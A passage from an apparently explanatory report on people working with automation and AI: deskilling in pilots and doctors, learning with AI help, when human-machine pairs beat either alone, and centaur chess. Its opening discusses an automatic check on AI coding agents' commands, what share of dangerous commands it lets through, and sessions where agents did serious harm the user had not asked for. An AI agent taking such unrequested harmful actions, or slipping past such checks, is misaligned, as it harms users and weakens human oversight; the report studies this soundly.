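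Anthropic published the test to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a poor human result. The check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and people caught only six that it let through. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen which method to use, so the gap may partly reflect the kind of work they did.

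The automatic check is close to what Fitts's group wanted in 1951, a machine that guards against errors, but a machine now does the work being checked too. This leaves the user with a smaller and more unusual job. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user may have been doing something else for an hour by then, and has to judge commands in work he did not follow, when something has already gone wrong. The 1,053 testers never faced this situation, but Endsley and Kiris's volunteers faced a similar one in 1995 and responded slowly.

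## What happens to skills that automation takes over

A pilot who flies badly by hand after the autopilot switches itself off may have lost the skill through lack of practice. He may never have learned it, because an autopilot did nearly all the flying from his first day in the job. Or he may be as skilled as ever but not know the aircraft's altitude or speed at that moment. Researchers use the word *deskilling* for both the lost skill and the missing training. The third case is the out-of-the-loop problem, which Endsley and Kiris studied in 1995.

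A pilot who has lost track of what the aircraft is doing may need only a minute with the instruments. A pilot whose skills are rusty needs a refresher, and one who never learned them needs a full course from somebody who still has them. Bainbridge worried that the generation after the first operators of automated plants would never learn the skills.

### Airline pilots

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, had them stop flying for four months, and then tested them. Their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had lasted well if they had learned them thoroughly. But the pilots had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognizing that something was wrong.

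Airline pilots spend their working hours beside a machine that is doing the flying, and watching it might preserve their skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep in practice. Only two ever also turned off the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which control movements to make. None practiced navigating by radio beacons without the navigation computer.

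The pilots mostly flew well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases on autopilot and in 5 of 48 in each of the two hand-flown conditions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing and climbing away, when a lot happens quickly. In one of the hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases.

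The pilots did worse at navigation. Nearly all of them could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven of the 16 were miles off in locating the point at which they should give up an approach, three descended below the permitted minimum, and only one completed the whole exercise without an error. The serious mistakes came when pilots no longer checked the chart, worked out where they were or thought about what came next.

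Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. When one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots never looked at the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

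Because the experiment tested each pilot only once, it cannot show whether anyone had once done better. It offers only a hint that disuse weakens skill. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 percent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors, and the correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 30 percent of the variation between pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the computer let their own navigation skill fade. With 16 pilots, it is just as possible that weaker navigators' minds wander more, or that mind-wandering makes pilots lose track of the flight that day without lasting harm to their skill.

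Other researchers have found that hand-flying suffers too. Ebbatson, Harris, Huddlestone and Sears reported in 2010 that airline pilots who had recently flown more by hand flew more precisely. *Flying the Needles* compared how closely long-haul and short-haul pilots followed the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. The long-haul pilots, who land far less often, did worse. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

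These results conflict less with Casner's than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while *Flying the Needles* scored every deviation. A pilot can fly less smoothly than before and still stay within 10 knots, which Casner and colleagues call "rustiness". The link with recent practice is the best evidence here that skills decay, though pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

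### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. People often cite the accident as a case of lost flying skill. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigator, describes the sequence. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings briefly disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode. One pilot then made control movements that destabilized the flight path. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it and recognized too late that the aircraft had left its path.

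Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) reports that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. So they lacked this skill because they had never learned it, not because it had decayed. The crew had also lost track of the current situation. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as attributing the excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", which the missing training made worse. When the autopilot disconnected, the crew had to take over an aircraft that was difficult to fly, for a time without a reliable speed reading.

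Several other causes had nothing to do with the pilots' skill. Airbus and Air France knew that the probes were deficient and had begun replacing them two days earlier, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. European regulators had studied probe icing and accepted that the failure was severe, but decided not to make replacing the probes mandatory. The A330 did not directly show pilots its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which determines whether the wing stalls. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

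Casner's simulator pilots met a similar fault, with every airspeed reading wrong, and all but one reached the stall warning. That makes the crew's first response look less unusual, although the simulator pilots had practiced only the usual emergencies and were not over an ocean at night. New probes would have prevented the accident regardless of the pilots' skill, and training at altitude might have prevented it even with the old probes.

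### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. At the end of 2021, four Polish centers began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others, at random. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only the examinations done without AI, from about three months before and three months after the system was introduced. It left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the change, while doctors were getting used to the system.

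| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Men | 38.0% | 45.4% |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, so they already had the skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, though these were too rare for the study to detect a modest drop.

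The patients' ages and sexes had changed, but the effects partly offset each other, because younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI arrived. They could adjust less well for the reason for each examination, which was unknown for 35 percent of patients before and 40 percent after.

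Workload is a more serious objection. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later figure omits the first 100 at each center, so the real increase was probably larger. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to seeing AI draw a box around each growth may search less actively without it. Those patients would be worse off, but a reminder might reverse the habit.

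A Norwegian trial tested whether such an effect lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least five millimeters.

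| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group of Norwegian doctors was significantly worse after they stopped using AI. For the experienced doctors, the trial was large enough to make a lasting loss as big as the Polish one unlikely. But their results did not improve with AI either, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Both results would fit a temporary change of habit, or a drop in Poland caused by workload.

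The results for inexperienced doctors come closest in this research to testing whether AI stops newcomers from learning. These doctors kept their earlier level, though several did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but that study had only six doctors.

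### Learning with AI help

Almost all experiments on students and programmers compare newcomers who learn a skill with an AI tool to newcomers who learn it without one. They measure whether the skill forms, usually within an hour or a week, so they are not evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant able to write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors. People who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and the gap was widest on finding errors. They finished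 the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
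| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by handing everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people without AI averaged about 65 percent, so asking about concepts or for explanations preserved learning but did not clearly improve it. Having the assistant fix errors was the slowest method and had the worst result. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned from the errors they had to solve alone. But the programmers chose their own methods, and the better or more curious ones may have been more likely to ask questions. Some groups were also very small. Both researchers worked with Anthropic, which sells an AI programming tool and so had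 no commercial reason to want this result.

Larger studies disagree on whether AI help harms learning overall, but they agree fairly well on how people should use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes several. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, those who had AI help did worse by about 0.42 standard deviations once they lost it, and the loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In a study of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that AI help raised later test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, those who had ChatGPT wrote better essays, but the researchers detected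 no difference in how much people had learned.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT finished one task in an average of 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 minutes for students without it. Right after the session, 85 percent of those who had worked alone could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48 percent of those with ChatGPT. In a later test, 41 percent of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. Forgetting a line is not a serious loss by itself, but a programmer who cannot remember any of the code he submitted is less able to explain why it fails.

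No study has yet followed newcomers for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that recent cohorts practice differently from earlier ones, in a style that resembles working with AI, but it could not establish that AI caused the change.

### Do the remedies work?

Pilots who have flown by hand recently fly more precisely, which supports Bainbridge's proposal of a short period of manual control in every shift. But the practice has to include the skill at risk. Casner's pilots mostly practiced with the flight director on, which works out the control movements for the pilot to make. Casner and colleagues thought this was probably not enough even to maintain instrument scanning, and it does nothing for navigation.

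In the Polish study, the AI system was off on random days, so the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations, or 47 percent, without it. That is far more manual work than Bainbridge asked for, but detection on those days still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular manual practice did not prevent it. Workload may have caused it instead, in which case the study is not evidence for or against manual practice.

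Simulators let people practice failures that would be dangerous in service. But in Casner's experiment, pilots who said they sometimes practiced puzzling instrument readings in training handled the three failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The Air France crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed but did not recognize that they needed it. Training that announces the fault in advance would not have helped them recognize it.

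An AI tool could make learners think before it answers. The studies of hints and explanations suggest that this would help, but their participants chose how to use the tool. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) was a better test because it assigned methods to its 82 participants. Some saw the AI's code and an explanation immediately, while others first had to work through an exercise. All of them then solved similar problems without AI. The most effective technique took learners through the problem one step at a time and asked what each step should do before revealing its code.

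Learning while using an assistant may take little extra time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything, and scored 65 percent instead of 39. Tools that write whole programs unprompted would widen that time gap, making it more tempting to skip the thinking. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning more.

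### Skills worth giving up

Some skills are not worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, gives the medical version of this argument about lost skills: "who cares if more cancer is identified".

The colonoscopy figures give a rough estimate of when the gains from AI outweigh the loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain is real, and using AI also lowers detection by 6.0 points whenever it is off, a clinic raises its overall detection rate only by using AI in more than 6.0 / (8.1 + 6.0), or about 43 percent, of its examinations. A clinic that always has AI gains the full 8.1 points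 and can let the unassisted skill decline, while one that has it two days a week detects less than it would without AI. A clinic whose doctors gain nothing from AI, like the experienced Norwegians, risks losing skill without any improvement in detection.

The argument for giving up a skill therefore depends on what happens when the machine is absent or wrong. If the system then relies on a person to do the work, people have to keep up the skill even though they don't need it on an ordinary day. The pilots of Air France 447 needed to be able to fly by hand at high altitude, because the aircraft was designed to hand them control when it lost its speed readings. Designers can remove this dependence by building a second machine that takes over or by making the process safe to stop. A colonoscopy, for example, can usually wait until the computer is working again.

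People also act as a fallback when they check a machine's work. A programmer who no longer remembers syntax can look it up, but one who never learned to find errors cannot tell when the AI's code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind in finding errors. A company could give up that skill too if another AI system caught the errors reliably, but to know whether it does, the company would need people who can still find the errors that both systems miss.

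## When a person and a machine together beat either alone

Having a person check a machine's work improves the result only if the two together do better than the machine alone. Researchers call it *complementarity* when the pair does better than either would alone. Many experiments compare the pair only with a person working without help, which is an easier test.

### Two baselines

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people classified texts and images while seeing an AI system's prediction. The table shows the share of correct answers on two of the tasks.

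| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Change from person alone | Change from the better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

AI help made people 14 points more accurate on the hotel reviews, but they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone. The right comparison depends on which arrangements are possible. In a colonoscopy, software can mark growths on the screen but cannot guide the camera, so the only sensible comparison is with the doctor working alone. When the machine could do the whole job, the pair should also be compared with the machine alone.

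### When overriding pays

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time and a person 80 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the machine gets wrong. In 100 cases, on average, both will be right in 72, only the machine in 18, only the person in 8, and neither in 2.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
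| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

If the person makes the final decision, he can change the result only in the 26 cases where the two disagree. He is right in 8 of them and the machine is right in the other 18, but he doesn't know which are which. If he never overrides the machine, the pair gets 90 right, and if he always does, it gets 80. If he overrides half the time at random, he corrects 4 errors and introduces 9 on average, for a total of 85.

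To improve on the machine's total of 90, the person's override rate must be more than 18/8, or 2.25, times as high in the 8 cases where only the person is right as in the 18 where only the machine is right. Overriding in 6 of the 8 and 3 of the 18 raises the total to 93. Overriding in 4 of the 8 and 6 of the 18 lowers it to 88, even though the person is still more likely to override when right than when wrong.

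The general condition is simple if accuracy is written as odds. A machine that is right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and the person's odds are 4 to 1. With independent errors,

required ratio = machine's odds of being right ÷ person's odds of being right

which here is 9/4, or 2.25. On the hotel reviews, if errors were independent, people would have needed a ratio of about 2.2. The ratio climbs steeply as the machine improves. The person in this table stays at 80 percent.

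| Machine's accuracy | Rescue cases per 100 | Spoil cases per 100 | Required ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 8 | 18 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 4 | 19 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 19.8 | about 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.08 | 19.98 | about 250 |

When the machine is 99 percent accurate, a person with perfect judgment about when to override it would add less than one correct answer per hundred cases. A person who overrides it in just one of every twenty cases where the machine is right and the person is wrong loses more than that.

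If the person is the stronger of the two, the condition is reversed. He has to defer to the machine more often when it is right than when it is wrong, by a factor greater than the ratio of his odds of being right to the machine's. If he ignores the machine, the result is still as good as the better of the two would achieve alone, whereas a weaker person who ignores the machine lowers the result to his own level.

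### Errors that coincide

People and machines often find the same cases hard. In the example, the machine makes 10 errors in 100 cases and the person makes 20. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2 cases on average. The more errors they share, the fewer of the machine's errors the person can correct.

| Cases both get wrong | Correlation of errors | Rescue cases | Spoil cases | Required ratio |
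| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.17 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 18 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0 | 10 | no ratio is enough |

In the last row, the person is wrong whenever the machine is, so he can only make the result worse. Eliminating shared errors entirely lowers the required ratio only from 2.25 to 2.

In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the automatic check let through about 116. At their overall refusal rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of those if their errors had been independent of the check's. They caught six, so they were less likely than usual to catch the commands that the check missed.

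*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives a mathematical treatment that starts from the same quantities and adds how well each party's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The override ratio depends on this separation, since a person who feels equally sure of all his answers has no basis for choosing when to override the machine.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when a question has many possible answers, not just yes or no, a person and a machine who exchange information can arrive at one that neither proposed at first. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats advice from earlier research to identify where a gain could come from before expecting one. The person might have different information, a different model of the world,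 or the ability to give kinds of answer that the machine can't.

### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

To override a machine, a person must judge when it is wrong. *Learning to defer* gives that judgment to a program, which decides for each case whether the machine or the person should answer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits David Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem, and later researchers extended it to several human experts.

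Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a "rejector" that assigns each case to either the classifier or a human expert. They prove that the system makes the fewest errors if the rejector assigns a case to the expert exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to get it right.

Applied literally, the Fitts list assigns a whole function to the person or the machine, whichever is better at it, while deferral divides the function case by case. Suppose there are 100 chest X-rays, 20 of which show tubes or other devices that make the software less accurate. The software is right on 95 percent of the ordinary X-rays and 70 percent of the others, while a doctor is right on 80 percent of each group.

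| Who reads the X-rays | Ordinary (80) | With devices (20) | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor reads all | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Software reads all | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Software reads the ordinary ones, doctor the rest | 76 | 16 | 92 |

The pair beats the software because the software's accuracy varies, even though the doctor is worse overall and has no special talent for the difficult X-rays. If a new version of the software reaches 85 percent accuracy on X-rays with devices, the rule stops sending them to the doctor.

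To apply the rule, the program needs an estimate of how likely this particular expert is to be right on each kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag get this estimate from a sample of the expert's past decisions on cases with known answers. The sample can reveal an advantage the expert has even when its cause, such as a doctor's knowledge of a patient's history, is missing from the program's data.

The method was tested on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Paid workers had labeled 5,000 of them, and a model trained on their labels predicted when an average worker would make a mistake. Its predictions were then used to simulate a worker on 50,000 more photographs. The simulated worker was right 95.2 percent of the time. The combined system reached 96.3 percent because its classifier specialized in what the worker did badly. The classifier answered about half of the cases itself and got 99.2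 percent of those right. An older method, which trains the classifier without regard to the worker and then compares how confident the two are, reached 95.1 percent, no better than the worker alone.

That gain may depend on having a fairly weak machine. Mozannar and Sontag mention that a well-tuned network of the same type reaches 96.2 percent alone, and in a related test they deliberately used a weaker one. Nearly all their experts were simulated, and some were perfect on certain kinds of picture and guessed at the rest. Real experts get tired, improve or lose practice, so a sample of their decisions goes out of date. A doctor who sees only the X-rays that software can't read is also in the position Bainbridge described, where automation has taken away the easy part of the job.

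Combining a person and a machine can improve accuracy while making errors less even across groups. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African American English and other tweets. The gap between the two rates was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but it grew to 0.45 when the older method combined them.

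Some online platforms already divide content moderation in a similar way. An algorithm removes material that is easy to recognize, and human moderators screen the rest.

### What the experiments add up to

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. A successor, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and adds new studies as they appear. Both report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

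| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of AI | mostly not generative | generative |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 (370 results) | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

In both analyses, people did better with AI help than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The larger loss in the second analysis does not show that the pairs' results are getting worse over time, because the margins of error overlap and the loss shrinks to −0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. Only 54 of the second analysis's 451 experiments measured the AI working alone, so about seven in eight could not have detected that a pair did worse than the better of the two.

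The average in the 2024 analysis combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = +0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but the design of the experiments probably contributed too. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision, so a stronger person could ignore bad advice and a weaker one could reject good advice. If the split holds for newer systems, pairs will lose their advantage on each task where AI overtakes people.

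The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better party alone on decisions with fixed options (−0.27) and slightly better at creating content (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the machine filling in routine detail. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI beforehand, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. By 2026 there was more evidence, and pairs did better relative to the better party in experiments with some division of labor. Those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, so dividing the work is still only a promising idea for designers to test.

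The later analysis also relied on AI agents to search for the papers, choose 420 of them and extract the numbers, which is an unusual weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from another company checked 30 more. The model found no wrong figures, but it matched only 83 percent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, mostly because it couldn't open some of the papers. The analysis draws on research in medicine, software engineering, education and creative work, and the results vary so much that a hospital or a software company can learn little about its own case from the average.

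Some recent human-machine pairs have outperformed both the person and the machine working separately. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with recommendations from a standard ordering algorithm. Those who also had a language model's advice scored 0.534 on average. A person with only the algorithm and a language model with only the algorithm both did worse, and the better of the two scored 0.484. The gain of about 10 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because the people working without the language model still had the algorithm's help, they were a stronger baseline than usual.

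### Chess with an engine

Chess has the longest record of people paired with machines competing against machines alone. In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, including chess programs, known as engines. A person playing with engines is called a centaur. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments on an internet server.

The first freestyle chess tournament began in May 2005. Two entries of the Hydra engine, running on 16 and 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). The winners were two amateurs with modest US ratings of 1685 and 1398, who used three computers and beat teams of grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Tyler Cowen, an economist who discussed freestyle chess at length in *Average Is Over*,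 and others concluded that a person with an engine is stronger than an engine alone, provided the person knows what he is doing.

Results over the next two years mostly supported this. About 30 engines entered the third tournament in 2006 without human help, and none reached the final. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the main stage of the sixth tournament, as Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. It finished sixth in the final, which Vasik Rajlich, the developer of the engine Rybka, won with his wife Iweta.

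Kenneth Regan, a specialist in computer chess, later compared freestyle games from the pairs' best years with games between engines of the same period. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a 2013 engine, stronger than any the players had, to judge every move. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 engine's choices, 85 were freestyle. But the freestyle players' mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines'.

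In November 2013, Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* that human-engine pairs might be losing their advantage over chess engines alone. At 30 or 60 seconds a game, people had added nothing for some time. At 90 minutes, the best pairs had been stronger than engines around 2008, but some players thought this was no longer true. At a day per move, people still helped. Cowen thought the most durable human contribution was noticing where engines disagreed and making them look deeper, though he expected serious disagreements to become harder to find.

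A chess tournament in early 2014 tested whether people playing with engines, known as centaurs, could beat engines alone at 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against unassisted engines, lost 13 and drawn 59 (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). If each decisive game had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in ten. Centaurs also played White more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White.

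Centaurs played 30 of the 96 games against Cryptic, a private engine running on powerful hardware. They won four, lost four and drew 22, so their whole lead came from games against other engines. A team that only matches the strongest machine has not shown complementarity. However, some of Cryptic's strength came from its hardware, and better hardware might have helped the centaurs as much.

One game from that tournament shows how a person could still help an engine find a better answer. A player with a winning attack exchanged pieces instead because several engines rated the attack as a draw. In Nickel's later tests, one popular engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes to rank the winning move first. Another, Stockfish, took three minutes, but it found the win in about half a minute if somebody entered the next few obvious moves by hand.

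### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines, so people should stay useful longest there. The 28th world championship final, which ended in 2016, still had a clear winner, with four wins in 16 games. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final in 2022, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he used to beat opponents with engines by finding moves the engines missed. In 2017 he defeated the reigning Russian champion with a bishop move that at first seemed to lose a piece.

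Edwards writes that engines based on neural networks changed this within about two years. He won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins followed an opponent's clerical error. In another game he planned to squeeze his opponent's position slowly, but the plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He changed course and drew. In a 2023 article for American Chess Magazine, he warned players against choosing a favorite opening that engines rate lower, because with Black it risks a loss.

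The next final began in 2022. In a forum thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) had counted 55 draws by November 2023 and joked that 17 copies of Stockfish were playing. One person replied that the only win might come from a player miscopying the engine's move. Ten players shared the title.

Draws alone don't prove that people add nothing. If both sides play almost without error, even a helpful person has few mistakes to exploit, and no unassisted engine played in these finals for comparison. But a person can match the engine by copying its moves correctly, so any human contribution would have to show up as wins, and those have nearly disappeared. On this evidence, the claim that a pair beats any engine held at 90 minutes a game until somewhere between 2008 and 2014, and in correspondence chess until about 2020. A program now also chooses which engine to trust, once the job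 of the human half of a centaur, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

People disagree about how far this applies outside chess. *Gwern about centaurs*, a LessWrong forum post, reports the writer Gwern's view that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years. One commenter objected that games with fixed options and full information are a poor guide to other work. Gwern replied that, in that case, the people who had cited centaur chess as a hopeful model should not have generalized from it either. That is fair, but the objection still matters, because in chess the players and the engine all see the whole board, while a doctor who has talked to the patient may know something that the software doesn't. That can produce rescue cases even when the software makes perfect use of its data, until somebody enters what the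 patient said into the software.

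## Which of the 1951 judgments still hold in 2026

The 1951 list assigned six abilities to people: detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing and recalling a great deal of information, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Chess tournament results show roughly when people stopped being able to improve on an engine, but no similar record exists for these abilities. The evidence consists of a 2015 survey of opinion and a mixture of trials and company reports from the past two years.

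### Opinion in 2015

For each of the list's eleven statements, de Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries whether people surpass machines or machines surpass people. Respondents agreed with the 1951 group except on detection, perception and long-term memory, where they thought machines had overtaken people.

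These answers show what people believed about machines, which may differ from what machines could do. De Winter and Hancock also found that the 1951 group had anticipated some of the disagreements. Respondents still rated humans above machines only in improvisation, induction and judgment, the abilities for which the group had offered its thinnest evidence. Nobody can measure these abilities well, so it is hard to show that a machine has caught up.

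### Passing a test and doing the job

Stanford HAI's survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, notes that AI systems master within months tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years. One such test, CORE-Bench, gives a system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the best systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later.

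In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out a new study, which is much harder than reproducing a finished one. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. Each question went to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

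The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, though that bias would matter more in a close case. The agents had also put their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance.

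Anonymous review would have removed the bias, but review decisions are an unreliable measure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that are accepted.

### The six abilities

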